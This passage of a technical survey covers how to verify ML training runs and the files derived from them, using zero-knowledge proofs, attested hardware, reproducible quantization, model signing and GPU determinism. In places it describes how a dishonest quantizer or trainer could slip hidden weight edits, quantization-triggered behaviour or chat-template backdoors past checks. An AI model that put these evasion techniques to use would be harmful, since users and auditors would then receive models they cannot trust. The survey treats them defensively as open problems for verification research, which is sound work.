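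| Confidential-DPproof | Logistic regression | 41,000 | About 100 hours | The whole private run |

The last system proves that training was differentially private. A zero-knowledge proof is most useful here, because publishing the seed would destroy the privacy and nobody can tell from the finished file whether training was private. The trainer can prove that the noise was correct while keeping it secret. But the trainer must not be able to choose the noise. One solution is for the trainer to commit to a secret random number before the auditor supplies a second one, and for the program to compute the noise from both.

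The proof that took 100 hours was for a small classifier trained on features already extracted from CIFAR-10 images. The protocol is also interactive, so the auditor has to stay online throughout and ends up with no proof that others can check. Anyone else who relies on the result has to trust that auditor.

### Checking the result of training instead of each step

ZKBoost, a system by Melissaris and colleagues, avoids repeating XGBoost training inside the proof. XGBoost builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. At every branch, it compares possible questions, such as whether an income is below some amount, and picks the one that most improves the predictions. Proving this directly takes a lot of computation because the proof has to sort the examples down each new tree without revealing where they go.

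ZKBoost starts from the finished trees. It finds the leaf that each example reaches and computes the running predictions. From these it computes the totals at every branch, going from the leaves up to the root, and checks that no other permitted question would have scored higher. Once the running predictions are fixed, the system can check all the trees in parallel. Melissaris and colleagues proved that the check accepts a set of trees if and only if the fixed-point training algorithm would have produced it from that data. On random forests, a simpler kind of tree model, their method was three to six times faster than an earlier system, even though it also hides the shape of the trees.

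This works because each branch is the best choice under a criterion that anyone can state once the earlier trees are known. Nobody knows a similar test for the weights of a neural network, which are the result of a long series of training steps, so Kaizen has to cover every step.

A trainer who proves that every step was correct may still be able to pick batches that forge the effect of deleted examples. To prevent this, *zkUnlearner* selects the batches with a *verifiable random function*. The function's output looks random, and the trainer can't influence it but can prove that it is correct. Random selection doesn't help if the dataset contains a near-copy of the deleted example, so the trainer also has to prove how similar the remaining examples' gradients are to the deleted one's. The protocol flags examples whose gradients are too similar.

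The same system attaches a secret committed bit to each piece of data and uses it to blank out any piece that has to be forgotten. A piece can be a whole example, a label, or a few pixels that show a face. The dataset and the equations stay the same size after a deletion, so observers can't tell how much the trainer removed.

### Proving the GPU's own arithmetic

To remove the mismatch between fixed-point proofs and floating-point models, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving the BF16 and 32-bit calculations that the GPUs actually carried out while pretraining a model on the scale of today's largest. Their method splits each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and digits, all of which are integers, and adds equations for the rounding rule.

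The shortcut for matrix products fails here because $A(Bv)$ and $Cv$ involve different additions and so round differently, which would make the test reject correct results. The proposal is to check a random sample of each product's entries instead. With a sample of 4,605 entries, the chance of missing an error that affects 1% of the product's entries is about $10^{-20}$. But a matrix of 2,048 by 16,384 has about 34 million entries, and if only one is wrong, the sample has a 0.014% chance of including it.

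The auditor also samples the steps. For a run of 100,000 steps, an example budget allows full proofs of ten steps and about 10,600 narrower checks. The paper calls the result "detection-grade". As with the audits of Open-1B, a single false step will probably go unnoticed.

Training must be deterministic here too. The trainer proves a step only when the auditor asks about it, and then has to rerun the step on a GPU to recover its intermediate values, which must match hashes from the original run bit for bit.

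The team has measured some of what this would require and estimated the rest.

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from deterministic training | 1.6 to 8.2%, rising with the length of the passages | Measured with a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100s |
| Bandwidth lost when GPUs that share a matrix product add repeatably | 64 to 89% | Measured |
| Constraints per multiplication and addition | About 90 | Estimated, with a range of 50 to 150 |
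| Proof of one full step with 405 billion weights | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs | Estimated |
| Total slowdown for the trainer | 2 to 10% | Mostly estimated |
| Time until a deployable proof of concept | About 36 months | Projected |

The paper's title overstates what this evidence supports. Nobody has yet produced a cryptographic proof of the backward pass of a full language model in its native floating-point arithmetic. The paper's first target is a transformer with a million weights, and it says that a fundamental obstacle there would require redesigning the protocol.

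Another problem is that the equations in their cost estimate round after every addition, as IEEE 754 prescribes. Khattak and Mikaitis found that an H100's tensor cores don't, so an honest run on that chip would fail these equations. The proposal acknowledges that each type of GPU needs its own set of equations, and lists finding a general way to write them as one of thirteen open problems.

### Proving a test result

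Liang and colleagues' own system, zkLLMPoT, is much faster because it leaves the training run out. It proves how well a committed language model does on a test:

1. The auditor chooses the measure, such as the loss, and the range of acceptable results.
2. The trainer fixes the equations for the model and commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test passages and reveals them.
4. The trainer runs the model on them and proves the result.

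The order prevents the trainer from adjusting the weights to suit the test. The passages should also be new, because a model may have been trained on a public benchmark before anyone committed to its weights.

For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and a passage of 512 tokens, proving took 41 to 59 seconds on an A100, and checking took less than half a second. Committing to the weights took another 138 to 206 seconds, but the trainer does this only once per model. The proving times are sums of separate benchmarks for the main operations, run on artificial inputs, not measurements of a complete proof of a real model's answer. At about 50 seconds per passage, a test on 10,000 passages would take one GPU around six days.

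Liang and colleagues compare these times with Kaizen's and conclude that their system certifies a training outcome more efficiently. The comparison is of limited use because zkLLMPoT proves a single forward pass, while Kaizen proves a training step and everything before it. Despite the "PoT" in its name, zkLLMPoT can't show which data or algorithm produced the weights, how many steps the run had, or whether training was private. It therefore can't supply the origin link for a theorem about training. It also can't rule out a backdoor unless the auditor happens to test the trigger. In their ethics statement, Liang and colleagues warn against treating a certificate as a guarantee of safety or provenance.

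It offers a test on fresh examples for a model whose weights are secret. But the result applies to an integer copy of the weights, so the company would have to serve that copy.

### Attested hardware

*Attestation* replaces the mathematical proof with a chip's signature. Modern processors and some GPUs contain a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated area designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or change its programs and memory. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the main product of such an environment as a certificate that a given output came from running a given program on a given input.

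For training, this could work as follows. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip. When the training program loads, the chip computes its hash. The program checks the hash of the dataset, trains the model and hashes the resulting weights. The chip then signs all three:

$$\mathrm{Sign}_{\text{chip}}\big(H(\text{program}),\ H(D),\ H(W)\big).$$

The user checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records and compares $H(W)$ with the hash of the downloaded file. Nobody has to repeat the run, and the trainer can use BF16, tensor cores and even atomic additions, because the certificate identifies the file the run produced. A fixed-point proof can't certify a model trained in ordinary floating point. Attestation could also suit private training, since the program could draw the noise inside the protected area without revealing it, even to the trainer.

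Producing the signature takes almost no time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the hashing speed of NVIDIA's BlueField-3 network card at about 10 gigabytes per second, so hashing Open-1B's weights would take a third of a second. Protecting the data that leaves the chip adds more overhead. A program on a single GPU can keep most of its work on the chip, but in a large training run the GPUs exchange gradients at every step and have to encrypt or authenticate them. The overhead therefore depends on how much the GPUs communicate, and the overhead of running a finished model on one GPU would be a poor guide to that of training on many.

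Attested hardware requires the user to trust more than a cryptographic proof does. If someone extracts a chip's key, or if the manufacturer issues a false one, any file can get a valid certificate. The chip's firmware must be free of exploitable faults, and someone has to read the training program, because its hash identifies the code without showing what the code does. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that only a handful of companies make such chips, which is a serious weakness if rival states are to rely on the certificates.

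A signature also doesn't show that the chip calculated correctly. One of the faulty GPUs in Zheng and colleagues' study could have run the right program on the right data, produced a corrupted gradient and signed the result. In a proof of every step, the equations for that gradient wouldn't hold.

When a model is trained on many GPUs, the chips have to check one another's certificates before the run starts and protect every message they exchange after that. Open-1B's 48 GPUs, for example, were in six machines. If the owner could alter a gradient on its way from one machine to another, the weights would be wrong even though every chip had correctly certified that it ran the right program.

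An outside auditor may want a record of this traffic too, but current hardware can't yet provide one. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, NVIDIA's Confidential Compute, its trusted environment for GPUs, has neither the interface nor the speed to hash the data that GPUs within one machine exchange. Between machines, an attested network card could do it, but a 400-gigabit-per-second link carries 50 gigabytes per second, five times what a BlueField-3 card can hash. They prefer a separate, auditor-owned device on the cable, because the card depends on its manufacturer's firmware and supply chain. They estimate that chips designed specifically for verifying training would take six to ten years to develop and deploy.

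Using attestation just for Liu and Sharma's recording program may be practical sooner. The program is secure only if the trainer can't tamper with it. Running it in a trusted execution environment would replace this assumption with trust in a chip manufacturer, but wouldn't make a single false training step easier to catch.

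## Keeping the link after training: conversion, quantization and serving

Few people run the exact file that a training run produced. Before a model reaches them, someone has usually changed its file format, stored its weights in fewer bits, perhaps trained it further, and loaded it on different hardware. Even a perfect audit of the training run covers only the file it produced. To apply a proof to the running system, the user has to know how each later step changed the model and whether the proved property still holds.

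### Changing the file format

Converting a model to a new file format can rearrange its weights without changing their values. The file's hash changes, but a proof about the weights still applies. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked one such conversion by repeating it. They converted the developer's release of a small language model to a 16-bit file in GGUF, the format used by the program llama.cpp, and the result matched the published file bit for bit. A newer version of the converter produced the same weights but different metadata, so the whole-file hashes would have differed.

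Converting weights to another format can round them. BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits, but FP16 covers a much smaller range. A BF16 weight with a magnitude below about 0.000008 can lose digits in FP16, and one with a magnitude above 65,504 is too large for FP16 to represent.

### Conversion to fewer bits

*Quantization* stores each weight in fewer bits, often about four. GGUF's common formats divide the weights into blocks, give each block a scale, and replace each weight with a small whole number called its code. In the simplest case, the program that runs the model multiplies the code by the scale to get an approximate weight. If the scale is 0.0199, a weight of 0.05 divided by the scale is 2.51, which rounds to code 3 and becomes 0.0597. If the scale is 0.0201, the result is 2.49, which rounds to code 2 and becomes 0.0402. So a tiny difference in how a computer calculates the scale can noticeably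 change the stored weight.

The quantized model is a different function from the original. A theorem about the output of training doesn't cover it unless the theorem includes quantization in the procedure or the property still holds after the change. In either case, the user needs to know that the quantized file came from the verified weights.

This is hard to establish for popular files. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and none recorded the compiler settings or processor type used for the conversion. GGUF has no field for them, so the omission is due more to the format than to careless publishers.

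The conversions are still often repeatable. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four well-documented repositories, but the published descriptions were enough for only one. They rebuilt seven on an ordinary Intel-type processor once they also knew whether the compiler fused multiplications with additions and which number format each group of weights used. In a separate test with fusion switched off, an Apple machine and an Intel-type machine produced identical files in all four formats, with no measurable loss of quality.

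Many quantizers use an *importance matrix*, a file of statistics that shows which weights matter most on some sample text. The publisher has to supply this file because recomputing it can give different values. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text, none of its 186 entries matched the original exactly, and quantizing with the new matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 groups of weights.

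Without an exact match, a dishonest quantizer can hide some changes. Liu and Tsai made about two million small, evenly spread edits to a model with 1.5 billion weights, and the statistical test they tried did not distinguish the edits from ordinary differences between machines. The test also failed to detect a change to the numbers for a single word that made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

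An exact match doesn't show that the quantized model works. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested 305 files from the official library of Ollama, a program for running models locally. Seven solved at most six of 164 programming tasks. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights, and all five matched exactly. These five were genuine conversions that had lost too much precision. For one model, adding an importance matrix raised the number of tasks solved at three precision levels from zero to between 76 and 113.

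An attacker can also prepare a full-precision model that behaves well until someone quantizes it. Liu and Tsai point out that an honest rebuild reproduces this attack exactly. A user worried about this attack can't rely on tests of the original weights.

### When a property survives a change

A proof about the original weights can still cover the converted model if the property holds by a large enough margin. Suppose the property requires some quantity to be positive, and for the original weights the quantity is at least $m$. The property still holds after conversion if conversion changes the quantity by less than $m$.

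A classifier might give the right class a score of 2.0 and the next-best class 1.2, a lead of 0.8. In the worst case, conversion lowers the first score and raises the second, each by the largest possible amount.

| Largest change to any score | Right class, worst case | Other class, worst case | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | −0.2 |

The argument guarantees the answer in the first row but not in the second, where the answer may still be right. The lead is the difference between two scores, so it can change twice as much as either one, and this classifier therefore tolerates changes of less than 0.4 per score.

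Proving the limit on the change is the hard part. In the last layer, a score is a sum of weights times activations (the numbers from the layer before). If no weight moves by more than $q$ and the activations $a_i$ stay the same, the score moves by at most $q\sum_i |a_i|$. With 1,000 activations no larger than 0.5 in absolute value and $q = 0.0006$, this limit is 0.3. But quantizing the earlier layers changes the activations too, and worst-case limits get looser with every layer. Measuring the change on test inputs gives smaller numbers, but they hold only for those inputs. For a property such as local robustness, running the verifier on the quantized file is often simpler.

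Bounds on average loss also tolerate small changes. If conversion raises the loss on every example by at most 0.02, a bound of 0.30 becomes 0.32.

Average accuracy can be measured instead, though equal scores can hide many changed answers. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In 145 of them the accuracies were identical, yet in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. To show that accuracy differs by less than a tolerance $m$, when the models disagree about correctness on a fraction $p_d$ of the questions, a test needs about

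$$n = \left(\frac{2.93}{m}\right)^2 p_d$$

questions. This gives an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% error rate if the true accuracies are equal. For a tolerance of two points and 14% disagreement, it comes to roughly 3,000 questions. Singh's own formula has 2.49 in place of 2.93 and gives about 2,200, but the chance of success is then only about 60%, because the test has to rule out a large difference in both directions. None of the 16 published claims of equivalence that Singh audited had stated a tolerance in advance.

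Other properties have no margin of this kind. A file with one changed bit is no longer the output of the recorded run. Showing that a large model has no backdoor would require a margin for every possible trigger, which nobody knows how to check. Claims about history, such as which documents a trainer used, don't depend on the model's scores and remain true of the original run. But the text used to compute an importance matrix is additional data, so a claim that nobody used a certain document must also cover that text.

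A differential privacy guarantee also has no margin, but it still holds after any conversion $T$ that doesn't use the private data. The converted file $T(F(S,r))$ falls in a set $E$ exactly when the original file falls in the set of files that $T$ sends to $E$. The privacy definition already covers every set of original files, so the same $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ apply after conversion. This argument fails if the conversion uses an importance matrix computed from the private records.

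### Merging and fine-tuning

*Merging* combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. No training run produced the averaged model, so a theorem about the runs doesn't cover it. If the loss were convex, the averaged model's loss would be no higher than the mean of the two original losses, but with neural networks it can be higher than both. A property proved for all weights within given ranges, one range per weight, still holds for the averaged model if both originals lie within those ranges, because their average does too, apart from rounding.

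Fine-tuning is another training run, with its own recipe and data. A theorem about the original training covers only the original weights, and a theorem about the fine-tuning may need to assume something about the weights it starts from. The fine-tuning record should therefore begin with the hash recorded at the end of the original run. Systems such as the one in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* can supply a cryptographic proof of the fine-tuning run and tie it to a record of where the data came from.

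Fine-tuning often changes only some of the weights, but according to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), current systems have to measure the whole model again after a small update. A Merkle tree with one leaf per group of weights would avoid most of that work.

### What a hash of the weights leaves out

Two systems with identical weights can behave very differently. A language model's *tokenizer* cuts text into tokens, and 26 of the 305 Ollama files lacked the field that names the tokenizer's first splitting rule. In one affected group of files, the program fell back on a generic rule and cut 6 to 8% of the prompt's tokens differently. The 16-bit version in that group solved 16 of the 164 tasks, although its developers had reported 65% on an easier version of the test with their own prompt. Patodiya doesn't attribute the failure to the missing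 field, because other files that lacked the field worked.

The *chat template*, which wraps the user's message in fixed text, is another gap. Liu and Tsai cite two attacks that put a backdoor in the template without changing the weights.

A *manifest* is a list of everything that determines how the system behaves, with a hash for each file. Liu and Tsai's manifest covers only the conversion, so a user who wants to connect a proof to a running system needs a longer one.

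| Entry | Why a verifier needs it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the original weights and of the training record | Connects the file to the run that the proof covers |
| Version and compiler settings of the converter, and type of processor | The same weights can give different converted files |
| Number format of each group of weights | A label such as "4-bit" doesn't determine it |
| Importance matrix | Nobody else may be able to recompute it exactly |
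| Tokenizer, chat template and configuration | They change the function without changing the weights |
| Serving software, precision, GPU type and number of GPUs | They affect rounding when the model runs |

### Signatures and provenance records

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) introduced a common format for signing models, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). The publisher lists the hashes of all the files, including the tokenizer and configuration, and signs the whole list once. NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue this way. By July 2026, the work had also extended to datasets and agent workflows, according to OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026).

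A user who checks the signature learns who published the files and that nobody has altered them since signing. But the check often doesn't happen. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that verifying a model when a server downloads it is still a manual step. A valid signature also doesn't prove that a quantized file came from the original weights, because a dishonest quantizer can sign an altered file.

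Other standards describe how a file was made. SLSA and in-toto, which come from ordinary software, record who built something, from what inputs and in which steps. CycloneDX ML-BOM and the SPDX AI profile list a system's models, datasets and software. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against treating any of these records as proof that a system meets a requirement. A 2026 draft by Sharif, an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, covers signatures for both full-precision and quantized weights. Liu and Tsai found that none of the model-specific formats they examined, including this draft, requires the importance matrix or enough detail to recreate the converter's environment.

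Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a gate that checks the evidence for claims about a model's training and release before admitting the model to a company's systems. So far they have outlined the design and a plan for evaluating it.

### Reproducible builds for models

Software developers faced a similar problem when users had a program's source code but ran a compiled file that someone else had built. They responded with *reproducible builds*, in which anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets the same bits. Liu and Tsai report that this now works for more than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux.

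*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* proposes applying the idea to AI models. Its first four requirements are a complete list of inputs, deterministic training, a fixed or fully described set of tools and hardware, and independent organizations that repeat the work and publish hashes. The next two require systems that modify themselves to log every change and to remain reproducible afterwards. The paper calls remaining reproducible after such changes an open research problem. The last requirement is that the scheme be affordable.

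Cost is the main obstacle for training. The paper accepts that requiring full reproduction of the largest models makes little sense at 2026 prices, and suggests starting with small models and checking samples of longer runs. It also allows a stated numerical tolerance where exact training is infeasible, which would bring back the difficulties of proof-of-learning.

Quantization is a much better candidate for independent rebuilding than training, since it takes far less computation and already repeats exactly in many cases. Liu and Tsai suggest that rebuilders post their results to a public log that nobody can edit afterwards, so ordinary users don't have to rebuild anything.

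### The same weights on different machines

Serving adds another source of variation even if every file matches. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the differences of up to nine percentage points that Yang and colleagues cite. It tested a 7-billion-weight reasoning model in 12 set-ups, combining two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The model always chose the most likely token, so in exact arithmetic its answers would have been identical.

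The nine-point figure is the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups (9.15 points), so the gap between the best and worst must be at least 17.5 points. However, the test had only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. On a test with 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about one point. With 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation was zero on the 30-problem test and 0.12 points on the 500-problem test.

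Full 32-bit arithmetic doubles memory use and running time. LayerCast, a method from Yuan and colleagues, uses less memory by storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 just before each calculation. This makes rounding differences much smaller, but the order of addition still depends on the GPU.

ReproFuse, the system in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (September 2026), removes this dependence from the matrix products. It doesn't use autotuning, and it divides each long sum at points that depend only on the size of the matrices. The team compared whole answers from three types of GPU on 12 combinations of model and test.

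| Method | Problems on which at least two GPU types gave different text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary 16-bit serving | 31 to 100% |
| LayerCast | 0 to 0.51% |
| ReproFuse | 0 in 11 combinations, 0.08% in the other |

The 0.08% was a single problem, and its final answer was the same on all three GPUs. The difference came from the attention code, which ReproFuse doesn't change. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. All the tests used one NVIDIA GPU at a time, so they don't cover a model spread over several.

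The margin argument explains these numbers. Rounding changes a token only if it erases the top-scoring token's lead over the runner-up. On the logarithmic scale that models use for scores, this lead was below 0.1 for about 1% of tokens, and the share below any smaller threshold was roughly proportional to that threshold. Moving from one GPU to another typically shifted the lead by 0.063 in 16-bit arithmetic. About 0.6% of tokens had a lead smaller than that, and about half of the shifts reduce the lead, so about 0.3% of tokens would change. At that rate, a 300-token answer has a 59% chance of changing somewhere. LayerCast's higher precision cuts the typical shift to about 0.00002, which lowers that chance to 0.03% by the same estimate, but only identical arithmetic rules out a change.

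A proof that a classifier's answer has a wide margin may therefore hold on any reasonable hardware, while a claim about the exact text of a long answer usually won't.

If the model runs on a company's servers, the user also has to know that the company is using the verified weights. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the server commits to all the intermediate numbers behind an answer. The client then picks a random path from the output back to the input and checks the calculations along it against the committed weights. Producing the evidence takes milliseconds, while a full cryptographic proof takes minutes. The method's main guarantee only covers swapping in a model that behaves substantially differently, so a lightly edited copy could pass.
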